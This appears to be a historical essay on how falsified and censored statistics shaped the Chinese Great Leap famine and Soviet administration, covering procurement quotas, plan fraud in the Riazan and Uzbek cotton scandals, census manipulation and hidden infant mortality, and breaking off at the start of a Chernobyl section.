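Meng and colleagues explain many of the deaths without assuming that anyone lied. They calculate that even after procurement, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Mortality was higher where food production per person was higher, although one would normally expect poor farming areas to suffer most in a famine. To make sure that inflated harvest reports had not created this pattern, they also estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population.

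Meng and colleagues attribute it to procurement quotas that the state set in advance. Suppose a fertile district normally grows 400 kilograms of grain per person and a poor one 260. The state plans to leave 220 kilograms per person in each, so it sets quotas of 180 and 40. Then both harvests fall by 20 percent. The fertile district grows 320 kilograms, hands over 180 and keeps 140. The poor district grows 208, hands over 40 and keeps 168. People in the fertile district have less to eat than people in the poor one, although they grew more. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths.

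Fan and colleagues object that the system was not always so rigid. Between 1954 and 1962, provinces whose harvests fell usually had to deliver less, except in 1959 and 1960. Fan and colleagues argue that the quotas stopped adjusting in those years because Beijing did not know the true harvests.

The two explanations overlap more than this objection suggests. Meng and colleagues attribute the inflexibility to a weak state in which political tensions made communication harder. But people would have died through their mechanism even if every official had been honest, because a truthful report that arrives after the grain has been taken cannot lower the quota. False reports made the famine worse by leading planners to expect a larger harvest and then hiding the shortfall.

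Officials' prospects of promotion also mattered. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, the rank below. Alternate members stood to gain much more status and privilege from promotion, while full members faced high barriers to reaching the Politburo. Provinces led by alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher, which corresponds to roughly 1.11 more deaths per 1,000 people. Kung and Chen attribute 16.83 percent of the excess death rate to political rank.

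An ambitious official could take too much grain even if Beijing knew the true harvest, so this finding is only partly about false information. But the same ambition also encouraged officials to exaggerate harvests, and planners who received the grain a province had promised had less reason to doubt its report.

These percentages can't be added up to give misinformation's share of the famine, because they measure different things. The 61 percent that Li and Yang attribute to moving resources out of farming and taking too much grain is a share of the fall in output, while the figures from Meng and colleagues and from Kung and Chen are shares of deaths. The causes also overlap. Planners moved workers off the land partly because they believed the reports of record harvests, so false reports caused some of the damage from that policy. The available studies support calling misinformation a major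 cause, but they don't support any particular percentage.

### What reached Mao

Dikötter bases his view that Mao ignored the truth partly on the many reports, some handwritten, that Mao received about the countryside. His most striking evidence comes from the minutes of the secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959 where Mao ordered the procurement of up to a third of the grain. Mao reportedly said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill.

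Someone who believed the official harvest figure could have given the order to procure a third of the grain without expecting anyone to starve. In March 1959 the official figure for the previous harvest was still 375 million tonnes. Taking a third of that would have left 250 million, which was more than China had really grown. Dikötter describes a third as much more than ever before, but Fan and colleagues put procurement at nearly 30 percent of the harvest in a typical year between 1953 and 1957.

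Mao's remark about letting half the people die is much more damaging if he meant it literally. Some historians read it as a figure of speech for cancelling half of the industrial projects so that the rest had enough materials. The wording alone cannot settle which he meant, so the context of the discussion matters more.

In *Telling the Truth* (2021), Yang Songlin also criticises Dikötter's use of sources, accusing him of generalising from a report on fewer than twenty counties and relying on inside information that nobody can confirm. Yang Songlin's own estimate of the death toll is far outside the mainstream, but that does not make his complaint about sources wrong.

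Yang Jisheng emphasises the system more than what Mao privately knew. The encyclopaedia article *Great Chinese Famine* quotes his description of people in Xinyang starving at the doors of grain warehouses while officials worried only about delivering their quotas. Those officials knew that people were dying beside full granaries, but they feared the consequences of missing a delivery.

Beijing had received some warnings by then, including the shortage reports of 1959 and Peng Dehuai's letter. Kung and Zhou (2020) suggest that high officials' compassion for their home areas influenced where the famine struck. If leaders protected their home areas, they must have known those areas were at risk. But Mao's home province, Hunan, was among the worst affected, and Liu Shaoqi seems to have understood the scale of the famine only when he visited his home area there in 1961.

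Mao could have failed to act because he did not know about the famine, did not care enough about the deaths to change course, or did not believe the reports, perhaps because he thought peasants were hiding grain or timid officials were making excuses. His reason could also have changed as the famine went on, or he could have known about hunger in some counties without accepting that it was killing millions.

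Mao's public statements are poor evidence of what he knew, because he had a motive to blame his subordinates. According to Garnaut, the prevailing view even at the January 1962 conference was still that some people in isolated districts had died of malnutrition, mainly because of natural disasters.

Mao's actions are more informative. His proposal to sow less grain suggests that he believed in the surplus in 1958. After Peng's letter and the cut in the official harvest figure in August 1959, he had less excuse for believing in it, yet he pressed on with the Leap. At that point he seems more likely to have disbelieved the bad news, or preferred not to find out, than to have been simply ignorant. After the news from Xinyang in October 1960, he sent people to investigate and reversed his policies within months. That is hard to explain if he had known and accepted the full scale of the deaths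 all along, although he might also have changed course because he had begun to fear for his own position.

Dated copies of the reports that reached Mao's office, with his notes on them, would show whether he knew. The orders he gave next would help to show whether he disbelieved the reports or was indifferent to the deaths. An order to search a starving county for hidden grain would suggest that he thought the report was false. If he told officials to keep feeding the cities and exporting grain while acknowledging that villagers would die, he believed the report and accepted the deaths.

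## Why did Soviet managers falsify reports, and why did inspection not stop them?

Soviet managers added fictitious output to their reports for decades, even in quiet years, whereas Chinese officials inflated their harvest figures during a political campaign that lasted about three years. A Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989 called the practice "a system". The state knew about it, and several agencies were responsible for catching offenders. The Soviet record therefore helps to show whether a ruler who suspects his subordinates of lying can protect himself by sending inspectors.

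### How the plan became income

A factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, or in some cases up to 200 percent. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) takes these figures from the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s.

Suppose a director earns 1,000 rubles a month, plus 300 if his factory builds the 100 tractors in its plan. He earns 1,000 rubles whether it builds 60 tractors or 99, so his whole bonus depends on the hundredth. If he is one tractor short on the last day of the month, the easiest way to get the bonus is to report a tractor that does not exist.

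Managers rarely claimed much more than the plan required, even though the state rewarded them for exceeding it, because planners tended to raise the next quota after a good result. In the sixteen cases where Harrison could establish exactly what managers had claimed, nobody claimed less than 100 percent of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9 percent. Most Soviet managers only wanted to appear to meet the plan, whereas the Chinese provincial leaders who doubled or tripled their harvests on paper were competing for Mao's favour.

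In Harrison's model, the manager needs real output *x* and fictitious output *f* to add up to the quota *π*. Each extra real tonne takes more trouble than the one before, because it requires overtime or scarce materials. Each extra false tonne also takes more trouble, because it is harder to hide and more people have to keep quiet. The manager lies up to the point where the next false tonne would take as much trouble as the next real one. A higher quota then increases both production and lying, and a bad harvest reduces production and increases lying. Harrison concludes that complete honesty is never the manager's best choice, but this holds only if the first small lie takes almost no trouble.

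### Hidden stocks, borrowed weeks and travelling butter

Deliveries were harder to fake than harvest estimates because a buyer noticed missing goods at once, as the customer did when the steelworks delivered 70 tons instead of 100. The buyer usually needed the goods to fulfil its own plan, so most frauds depended on giving it a reason to stay silent.

Managers' safest method, which did not involve the buyer, was to hide spare materials, workers or land from the planners and use them when they were falling short. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan sowed land it had not declared, which made its yield per hectare look higher than it was. The cotton was real, so no customer had cause to complain. Harrison found only five cases of this kind, and in all of them an insider had reported the manager for other abuses too.

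Other managers counted the following month's output towards the current month's plan. In 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, told Moscow on 31 August that it had met its August plan, which it completed on 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to build. The regional Party secretary found out and told the director to make up the shortfall quietly by 5 October. The director reported success on 2 October but did not finish the work until 15 October. The fraud came to light after the factory won third prize in a national competition, probably because the workers, who knew it did not deserve a prize, began to grumble.

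A buyer who signed for unfinished goods in effect lent them to the seller. Harrison explains that buyers usually agreed because they wanted to keep the seller's goodwill and feared worse treatment if they refused. Under the plan, they generally had to take what their assigned supplier sent, whereas in a market they might have found another. The arrangement lasted until the arrears grew large enough to endanger the buyer's own plan.

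Some of the goods reported were never going to arrive or were unfit to use. A transport depot invented journeys for its drivers. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's leaders accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and drainage, and some had no roofs. The people who should have rejected the flats had a stake in the building plan. In 1959 the city's executive had shared out a million-ruble bonus for a construction plan that it had first reduced and then failed to complete properly. The residents, who had no share in the bonus, made the scandal public.

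The largest schemes counted the same food more than once, or counted food that did not exist. In December 1958 officials in Krasnyi Kholm, a district north of Moscow, were short of their quota of 38.4 tonnes of dairy products. They sent agents to buy butter from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns, and delivered it to the state as if local farms had made it. The agents bought only a tonne and a half. Shops charged more than the state paid, so the farms lost money on every kilogram. The purchases also left less butter for families in the towns.

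In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes that the farms promised to deliver in the spring. The state's buying office paid 340 rubles a tonne, or 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms had to buy back the missing crop at the retail price of 700 rubles a tonne, or 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had sold potatoes and the buying office had resold them at a profit, so both had met their plans. But the farms had lost 720,000 rubles, and the workers in eastern Ukraine who were supposed to get the potatoes received none. The Ukrainian government had allowed the use of such receipts when deliveries fell behind.

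### What the archives show

On 16 July 1946 the Soviet government issued a secret decree against *pripiski* and told prosecutors and courts to stop being lenient. Courts across the country held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947. Prosecutors charged 249 people in the first four months, and the courts convicted 242 of them. Most went to prison and four were sentenced to death. The campaign was small by Stalin's standards. In 1948 the courts jailed more than 300,000 people under a new law on theft of state property.

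Harrison studied summaries of 59 of these trials and the files of the Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by Party members. Most managers belonged to the Party, and prosecutors could not try a member until the Party had expelled him. The commission's files contain 101 investigations of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962, and investigators considered 88 of the complaints substantiated.

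| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven cases | 59 | 88 |
| People accused | 163 | 454 |
| Average number accused per case | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Largest group | 12 | 76 |
| Average fraud as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Average loss to the state (rubles) | 124,000 | 1,675,000 |
| Median loss to the state (rubles) | 20,000 | 329,000 |

The average monthly wage was about 570 rubles in 1946, so the median fraud that came to trial was worth nearly three years' pay. But the files record the loss in only about half the cases, and the share of the plan in even fewer. Schemes that counted food twice involved more than twelve people on average, compared with five or fewer for other types.

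The courts punished conspiracy more heavily than fraud by one person. Harrison estimates that each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence in a case and about a year to the longest. Courts inside the Russian republic gave lighter sentences than courts elsewhere, which he attributes to better connections or greater political value. These estimates are rough because he had usable data from fewer than 60 trials and knew the size of the fraud in only some of them.

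Outside such campaigns the Party was lenient. Four out of five of its investigations ended with nothing worse than a transfer to another post, and investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the penalty and the size of the fraud. After a bad month, a manager was sure to lose his bonus if he told the truth but ran only a small risk of a reprimand if he lied.

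### The frauds nobody found

Harrison's two samples contain only frauds that somebody discovered and officials chose to record in Moscow, so they cannot show how common lying was, and the typical lie was probably smaller than they suggest. Emigrants told interviewers that small deceptions were normal and large ones were foolish. One former ministry official explained, "Everyone is checking up all the time."

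Harrison estimates the number of missing cases by borrowing a ratio from research on scientists, 2 percent of whom admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent to lesser malpractice. If Soviet managers had the same habits, 300 major frauds would imply 5,100 minor ones. If a third of the major frauds reached the files, the files would contain 100. Harrison judges that only about one recorded case in twenty was minor, so the files would also contain about five minor frauds, or one in every thousand committed. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because Soviet managers may have behaved quite differently from scientists, and Moscow's investigators may have picked out the larger cases.

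He also argues that groups of three to five people were the best at avoiding detection, because a smaller group could not cover every part of the story and a larger one was more likely to contain a traitor. As support, he cites a shortage of groups of this size among the recorded cases. This evidence is weak. His counts for the trials add up to 48 instead of 59, and 34 of the Party investigations involved three to five people, which does not suggest a shortage.

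Harrison's case that fraud came in waves is stronger. The Party investigations cluster in the war years, around 1952 and above all in 1960. Each extra case in a year went with an increase of about 12 percent in the average loss, whereas stricter policing at the later peaks should have turned up smaller offences. The control commission admitted in 1961 that it had neglected warnings about false reports in agriculture. Harrison suspects that managers copied others they saw getting away with it. These waves also make official year-to-year changes in output harder to trust.

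### Why the inspectors failed

Stalin expected Gosplan and the agencies for statistics, Party discipline and policing to tell him the truth. But the officials nearest to a fraud usually benefited from it. Regional Party secretaries, like ministers, were responsible for whether the factories and farms below them met their plans, which is why the secretary in Chelyabinsk helped the tank factory hide its delay.

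Inspectors who found a broken rule often could not tell whether the manager had broken it to do his job or to enrich himself. Managers had to break rules to get anything done, and a director who hid steel to finish his tanks left much the same evidence as one who hid it to sell. The Party would lose capable and loyal managers, who were scarce, if it punished both, and would encourage thieves if it excused both. Since almost everyone had broken some rule, superiors could also hold back the evidence and use it to control their subordinates, and some preferred to promote people with a compromised past.

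The inspectorates relied heavily on informers inside the enterprise. Nicholas Lampert, whom Harrison cites, found that Soviet whistle-blowers could expect few rewards and many penalties. They complained to distant authorities about people they worked with every day, and those people retaliated. In June 1947 the state made it a crime not to report certain offences by others, which suggests that people were reluctant to come forward. By the late 1950s the control commission was receiving more than 10,000 petitions a year from Party members and investigating about 1,000. Its files contain an average of five investigations of plan fraud a year.

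### The Riazan meat campaign

In December 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, launched a drive to match American meat consumption within a few years. He chose Riazan, a farming province south-east of Moscow, to lead it. Its Party leader, Aleksei Larionov, had recently reported that milk output had tripled, but part of the reported increase was fictitious.

*Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) uses Party archives to reconstruct what followed. Riazan's plan for 1959 was 51,000 tonnes of meat, slightly more than it had delivered the year before. On 30 December 1958 its Party conference pledged 75,000. A few days later an official arrived from Moscow with a request, supposedly from Khrushchev, to pledge 150,000. Larionov agreed, and by 9 January the promise was on the front page of *Pravda*, the Party newspaper.

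On 1 October 1959 the Riazan region was 25,000 tonnes short of even its second "plan" of 51,000 tonnes. More than 26,000 tonnes then appeared in ten days. Larionov called the district secretaries together and asked his closest allies first whether they would deliver the third plan. They promised to, and the others followed. According to one of those present, nobody asked how they would do it. A special "meat commission" telephoned districts at night to demand hundreds of tonnes by morning. On 16 December Riazan announced that it had reached 150,000 tonnes, and the national press celebrated.

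A later investigation found out where most of that meat had come from:

| What Riazan counted | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Its own production | 60,000 |
| Meat and livestock bought on the market, often in other regions | 39,500 |
| Cattle counted towards the plan but left on the farms to fatten | 31,200 |
| Sales of meat that existed only on paper | 16,800 |

The purchases were legal, but they cost 237 million rubles and added nothing to the country's food supply. The rules also allowed farms to count thin cattle in one year and deliver them the next, but some of these animals were counted twice and others did not exist. The paper sales required farms, shops, buying offices and accountants to exchange false receipts. Gorlizki thinks the investigators underestimated these sales.

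Inspectors came close to the truth several times. In the spring of 1959 the agriculture ministry discovered deception on eleven state farms, but Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow and got the inquiry stopped. In October the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical office became suspicious of the 26,000 tonnes and sent two officials to Riazan, but the office recalled them when Larionov demanded it. When a statistical inspector found irregularities in the district of one of Larionov's closest allies, Larionov had the inspector fired. The regional head of the KGB, the security police, asked Larionov for permission to follow up anonymous letters about the same district, and Larionov refused.

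In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked for a local procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev and the control commission that shops and farms had traded papers until the plan was complete. He asked, "What about the meat? Where is the meat?" Five weeks later the district's Party secretary assembled 43 people to deal with him. Thirteen speakers used confidential information about his past to denounce him as a drunkard and a degenerate, and called for his expulsion from the Party. More than 60 local dignitaries signed a statement that he was lying. Evtiukhin backed down. Officials in another district answered a similar warning with about 60 signatures, and a senior official in Moscow later said he had believed them because so many comrades had signed.

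By then Larionov had promised 200,000 tonnes for 1960. The region had slaughtered animals it needed for breeding, its collective farms owed almost 350 million rubles, and Soviet shops still lacked the promised meat. During the summer, reports of fraud became impossible to suppress. Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960, just before Moscow was due to dismiss him. Harrison places his death after the scandal became public in January 1961, but Gorlizki gives an exact date, and Larionov's successor was already in office that January.

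The central leadership then protected itself with its own false figure. In December 1960 Dmitrii Polianskii, a member of the Party's top committee, told a closed meeting that Riazan had really produced 60,000 tonnes. A week later the official line was that the region had fulfilled "two plans", or 102,000 tonnes, and had cheated only on the third. This spared Khrushchev, who had publicly vouched for Larionov. Five leading officials in Riazan lost their Party membership, but nobody was prosecuted. In May 1961 a decree made false accounting punishable by up to three years in prison.

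Harrison points out that the lies may have done less damage than honest obedience. If Larionov had tried to meet his pledge with real meat, he would have slaughtered far more of the region's cattle. The fraud still did harm, because the false success encouraged other regions to make similar promises. Kometchikov, in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, describes the same struggle for "big meat" in neighbouring Tula.

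Fear does not fully explain the scale of the fraud in Riazan. Gorlizki compares it with Kirov, another farming region, whose leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, bullied his subordinates at least as hard and was obsessed with beating Riazan, yet Kirov's paper sales came to less than 1,000 tonnes in 1959. Gorlizki argues that Pcheliakov sacked people so often that they never learned to trust one another with a secret. Larionov protected his subordinates. Of the eighteen district secretaries he relied on most in 1956, fifteen were still in office in May 1960, and paper sales were heaviest in districts run by his oldest allies. Two regions are too few to prove the point, and Larionov also had unusually good friends in Moscow. But the comparison suggests that frightening officials is not enough to produce a large fraud that needs many signatures.

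### The Uzbek cotton affair

Sharaf Rashidov led the Communist Party of Uzbekistan from 1959 until his death in 1983. The republic grew most of the Soviet Union's cotton. For the second half of the 1970s, planners demanded six million tonnes of raw cotton a year from it. Cucciolla (2017), in *The crisis of Soviet power in Central Asia*, argues that reaching this figure, whatever it took, became a condition of political survival for the republic's rulers. This gave them a strong reason to falsify harvest figures, and they had plenty of room to do it because Moscow had left them largely alone in return for loyalty and cotton.

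Officials allegedly overstated how much cotton farms had planted, harvested and sold, and collected state payments for cotton that nobody had grown. *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the fraud had brought them billions of dollars, and that hundreds or even thousands of people lived mainly by giving and taking bribes. Investigators made these claims while the cases were still open. Cucciolla adds that only part of the corruption concerned cotton, and that many of the officials involved were not Uzbeks.

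The affair came to light in 1983 through an inquiry into bribe-taking by police and trade officials in the city of Bukhara. The leaders of the republic's KGB had exposed the bribery, and Rashidov then had them removed from Uzbekistan, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Up Against the “Mafia”*. Their removal left the investigators from Moscow, led by Telman Gdlian, largely isolated. But Yuri Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982, was campaigning against corruption and had more reason than his predecessor to back the investigators. *The great Uzbek scandal rocks Russia*, a newspaper report of October 1984, dates the real breakthrough to Rashidov's death in 1983.

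Moscow then purged the republic, sent in officials from outside and pursued thousands of people. *The Last Purge* (Cucciolla, 2026) treats this as the last large anti-corruption purge of the Soviet era. *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) shows that the Uzbek press covered the scandal extensively as a corruption case until 1989, and that the leaders of newly independent Uzbekistan then recast it as persecution of the Uzbek people. Each account served the government that promoted it, so neither is a reliable guide to how much cotton was missing.

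The documented investigation into the cotton fraud began with bribe-takers in Bukhara and gathered force only after Rashidov had died and could no longer obstruct it. *COTTON IN UZBEKISTAN* (Facts and Details) gives a popular alternative account, in which satellite pictures of land that was supposed to be under cotton revealed the fraud. This is plausible, since an empty field is easy to see from above, and somebody in Moscow may well have looked at such pictures, but it remains unconfirmed. Pictures would also have missed some kinds of fraud. They could not easily show that a real field had yielded less than its farm reported, and on the Uzbek farm that hid land from the planners in 1958, they would have shown too much cotton instead of too little.

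## What did secrecy and censorship do to Soviet national statistics?

In the cotton affair, officials in a republic deceived the leaders in Moscow, but the leaders themselves falsified population statistics. In January 1934 Stalin told a Party congress that the Soviet population had reached 168 million by the end of 1933. Mikhail Kurman, who worked in the statistical administration, later recalled that Stalin had added about 8 million to the statisticians' estimate on his own initiative. In a later conversation, Stalin told the head of the administration that he himself knew which figure to give. The archives support Kurman's account. According to the demographer Mark Tolts in *The Failure of Demographic Statistics*, the internal estimate for the start of 1934 was 160.5 million, and the population had fallen during 1933.

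The Soviet population had fallen because of the famine of 1932–33, which the government concealed. One estimate puts the losses from famine and forced collectivisation at about 7 million people. In December 1935 Stalin claimed that births exceeded deaths by about 3 million a year, and offered this as proof of Soviet prosperity.

### The census of 1937

A census threatened these claims because it counted people directly, instead of adding births to an old total and subtracting deaths. On 6 January 1937, enumerators counted 162 million people, including soldiers and the political police. If both of Stalin's statements had been true, there would have been about 177 million, or 15 million more. Earlier projections based on natural growth had been as high as 186.4 million, according to von Geldern's *The Lost Census*.

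In his report to Stalin, Kraval' did not mention the famine and blamed the gap on the offices that registered births and deaths. But his regional figures showed that industrial regions and most of the non-Russian republics had grown quickly, while farming areas in Ukraine, Kazakhstan, the Volga and the North Caucasus had done badly. Kraval' wrote that resistance by "kulaks", the regime's name for better-off peasants, had affected population levels there. In the Dnepropetrovsk region of Ukraine, the rural population had fallen by 26.3 percent since 1926.

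Many of those people had moved to the towns, and the birth rate had been falling, so the shortfall is not a count of the dead. But moving to a town does not lower the national total, and the worst regional figures came from the areas the famine had hit hardest.

Kraval' was right that the registers had missed deaths, partly because of compartmentalised secrecy. The statistical administration received no reports of deaths among exiles and prisoners, or of the number of executions, so its running population total still included people the state had killed.

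He also pointed out that the population was growing by 1 percent a year, faster than in England or Germany. Kraval' was nevertheless the first victim of the census, and his assistants soon followed. In 1939 the American magazine Time reported that the missing census and missing statisticians had raised doubts about Soviet military strength, while the Soviet Union was negotiating a pact with Britain and France.

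The government held another census in 1939. This time it published a total, after increasing it:

| Date | Internal estimate or count (millions) | Public figure (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1934 | 160.5 | 168 |
| January 1937 | 162.0 | none |
| 1939 | 167.3 to 167.6 | 170.6 |

The new head of statistics, Ivan Sautin, reported a preliminary census total of 167.3 million people to Stalin on 10 February 1939, according to Statmuseum's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. A month later Stalin announced 170 million. The statisticians reached the official figure partly by adding 1 percent to the results. The population in 1939 was still below the level Stalin had claimed for 1933.

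They also planned to reassign the census forms of 759,550 prisoners to other parts of the country, to hide the concentration of labour camps in the north and east. Secret letters show that they sent 758,743 forms to Ukraine and Kazakhstan to disguise the losses from the famine. Tolts infers that these were the prisoners' forms. The two totals almost match, and 92.3 percent of the forms belonged to men, close to the 91.6 percent in the camps. Together with other additions, the forms inflated Kazakhstan's population by 13 percent and made Russians appear to outnumber Kazakhs there. Tolts estimates that Kazakhs were actually the larger group, at 40.4 percent of the population to the Russians' 38.4 percent.

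### The missing death rates of the 1970s

After the Second World War Stalin kept even the total population secret. His successors published it again, and they began to boast about the nation's health as it improved. In 1967 Leonid Brezhnev announced that average life expectancy had reached 70 years, although it had been falling since 1965.

Soviet statisticians normally published life expectancy for two-year periods. The figures for 1969–70 and 1970–71 were 69.3 and 69.4 years, which both round to 69. To keep Brezhnev's figure of 70, they first reported that number for a single year, from mid-1970 to mid-1971. Later they published a figure of 69.50 for the four years from 1968 to 1971, which rounds up to 70.

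The official Soviet infant mortality rate, the number of babies per 1,000 live births who die before their first birthday, rose from 26.4 in 1973 to 31.4 in 1976. The increase was too large to hide by rounding, and the state stopped publishing the rate. For years the statistical yearbook repeated that only 3.2 percent of newborns died before the age of five. By 1976, 3.14 percent were dying before the age of one, so the yearbook's figure left room for almost no deaths between the ages of one and five.

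The state withheld figures for military reasons as well as to avoid embarrassment. The armed forces considered the population's age and sex structure strategic information, and even had the sex of newborn babies withheld. The level of secrecy varied. Figures on homicides, suicides and deaths from plague or cholera were state secrets that very few statisticians could see. The age structure appeared in numbered copies "for official use only". Infant mortality could be published openly with special permission, which in practice was given only in places where it was low, such as the Baltic republics.

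### How outsiders reconstructed them

In 1980 two Western specialists, Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach, published *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR*. They pieced together rates for 1975 and 1976 from scattered Soviet publications, filling gaps with assumptions. They raised the rates to make them comparable with Western ones, because Soviet statistics left out some very premature babies who died within a week. Davis and Feshbach found that changes in mothers' ages and in where babies were born explained little of the rise, so they blamed causes such as drinking, poor medical care and influenza. A 1981 review in The New York Review of Books concluded that the country was in "a devastating health crisis".

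A writer using the pseudonym Maksudov doubted that the rise was so large. The CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982) reproduces and assesses his article. He noticed that infant mortality had risen faster in the Soviet Union as a whole than in Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic republics, so the rest of the rise had to come from Central Asia and the Caucasus, which published no rates. Their rate could be calculated from the others. For example, if the national rate were 31 and republics with two-thirds of the births had a rate of 25, the remaining third would have a rate of 43, because two-thirds of 25 plus one-third of 43 is 31.

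When Maksudov did this with the real figures, infant mortality in the southern republics seemed to fall by more than 20 percent in 1960, stay level for twelve years and then jump by 50 percent in four. He concluded from this odd pattern that local offices had missed about 30 percent of infant deaths before they improved their records. On that basis, the true national rise in the 1970s was only 10 to 15 percent. *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), an article in a Soviet paediatrics journal, gives the reported rise between 1972 and 1976 as 37.1 percent. If Maksudov was right, better registration accounts for between three-fifths and three-quarters of that increase.

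*Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union*, by Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver, goes further and calls the evidence for any real increase in infant mortality weak. Anderson and Silver (1997), in *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels*, also point to falsification by local officials, who probably recorded some first-year deaths as deaths in the thirteenth month, which kept them out of the infant mortality rate. Reported infant deaths were lowest in December and highest in January, which is hard to explain except by the way offices recorded them.

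Better registration can't explain the whole rise, however. In *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union*, Brainerd (2006) found from archival records that the rate rose by 14 percent in Moscow between 1971 and 1975, and by nearly 60 percent in Khabarovsk, in the far east. Developed regions of Russia had registered almost all births and deaths for decades, so some of the rise was probably real, but nobody has established how much.

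The censorship also led outsiders to suspect that infant mortality was higher than it was. Around 1980, Feshbach thought it might be as high as 40 per 1,000. When the government resumed publishing the figures in 1986, the Los Angeles Times reported the official rate for 1980 as 27.3. Even adjusted upward by 22 to 25 percent to account for the Soviet definition, that rate is only about 34.

The outsiders' conclusions about adults were better supported. The CIA memo estimated that male life expectancy had fallen from 66 years in 1965 to 62 in 1980. Anderson and Silver consider the rise in deaths among Russian men real, because the records for people of working age were fairly reliable.

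### Nove's law of equal cheating

Recorded infant mortality rose partly because officials were missing fewer deaths than before. Changes in the amount of cheating can distort economic growth figures in the same way. In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that this was not a serious problem. Managers exaggerated their output, but he saw no reason to think they exaggerated more in one year than in another. His argument became known as the law of equal cheating.

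Suppose real output grows from 100 to 105 and managers overstate it by 10 percent in both years. The reports show 110 and then 115.5. Both figures are too high, but growth is still 5 percent. In general, if real growth is *g* and the exaggeration is *c*₁ in the first year and *c*₂ in the second, then

reported growth = (1 + *g*)(1 + *c*₂)/(1 + *c*₁) − 1

When *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal, they cancel out. If the exaggeration rises from 10 to 12 percent, reported output is 117.6 in the second year and growth appears to be 6.9 percent. If everyone reports honestly in the second year, reported output falls from 110 to 105. That looks like a recession, which gives any official who wants to correct the figures a reason to hesitate.

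Harrison notes that nobody had tested Nove's law against hard evidence, and that economists accepted it largely because it was convenient. Gregory Grossman and Stephen Shenfield suspected that managers lied more when plans were more demanding. The Party's files record waves of fraud, which support their suspicion, so the law is more reliable for averages over several decades than for single years.

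### Rival estimates of growth

In 1987, as censorship eased, the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin challenged the official growth figures in the magazine *Novyi mir*. Officially, national income had grown about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, or 8.2 percent a year. Khanin and Selyunin estimated that it had grown six- or sevenfold, or 3.2 to 3.5 percent a year. The American economist Abram Bergson and the CIA put growth at a little over 4 percent a year.

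Fictitious output explains only part of this gap. When a factory replaced a product with a slightly different one at a higher price, the official index could count the price increase as extra production. The official figures also left out most services, which Soviet doctrine considered unproductive. Western economists used their own methods to correct for such problems, but still depended heavily on Soviet reports of coal, steel and grain production.

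The rival estimates all show that growth slowed. Brainerd gives the Bergson and CIA figures as 6.0 percent a year in the 1950s and 2.0 percent in 1980–85. She also checks living standards using people's heights, which no manager had a reason to falsify. Russian men's average height increased by about 1.8 centimetres per decade between the 1940 and 1970 birth cohorts, but barely increased for those born after about 1970. Height depends on food and disease as well as income, so height data can't show which growth rate is right. But they suggest that the improvement before 1970 was real and that living conditions then stopped improving, even though the estimates of national income kept rising.

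### Did the leaders have better figures?

Soviet leaders had more figures than the public. Stalin had seen the true census totals, and Party and government bodies later received statistical volumes marked "for official use only". When Brezhnev's government stopped publishing infant mortality, its statisticians kept calculating it.

But secret figures were only as accurate as the reports statisticians based them on. If a village office in Central Asia failed to register a death, the secret figures missed it too. Brainerd compared handwritten regional totals of infant deaths in the archives with the published totals for Russia, and almost all matched. This is evidence against the existence of a second, more accurate set of figures, at least for infant deaths in Russia. Anderson and Silver add that no large store of reliable unpublished population data came to light after 1991.

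The leaders could therefore avoid being misled by their own censorship but not by their subordinates' omissions, while officials lower down had to cope with both. In the 1989 census, statisticians hid the secret towns that served the nuclear and weapons industries by listing about 396,000 of their inhabitants in other regions. Tomsk province had about 1,076,000 people, but the published census showed 1,002,000. An official who used the published figure to ration food there would have planned for 7 percent too few people, unless the secret towns had their own supplies.

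Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023) treats such harms as part of a trade-off. The Soviet leaders wanted both exclusive control of the state and a more capable state. Some secrecy helped with both, but beyond a certain point, more secrecy made the regime safer while weakening its capacity to govern. A ruler who cares about both aims will go past that point, because when capacity is at its highest, a little more secrecy adds security and reduces capacity by almost nothing. On this view, the leaders could rationally accept some bad administration in order to stay in power. But secrecy also hid the trade-off from the public, who could not judge whether too much capacity was being given up.

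The infant mortality figures show that a state could hide a problem and still work on it. The official rate fell from 31.4 in 1976 to 27.3 in 1980, while it was still secret. In the 1980s the health ministry and the statisticians tried to improve the registration of infant deaths.

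## What did secrecy do before and after the Chernobyl explosion?

Soviet health officials at least had the secret figures they needed, but vital information did not reach the people who ran the country's nuclear reactors. On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded seconds after an operator pressed the button that should have shut it down. Specialists in Moscow had known for more than two years that the shutdown system could briefly increase the reactor's power in some conditions.

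### Two faults in the design

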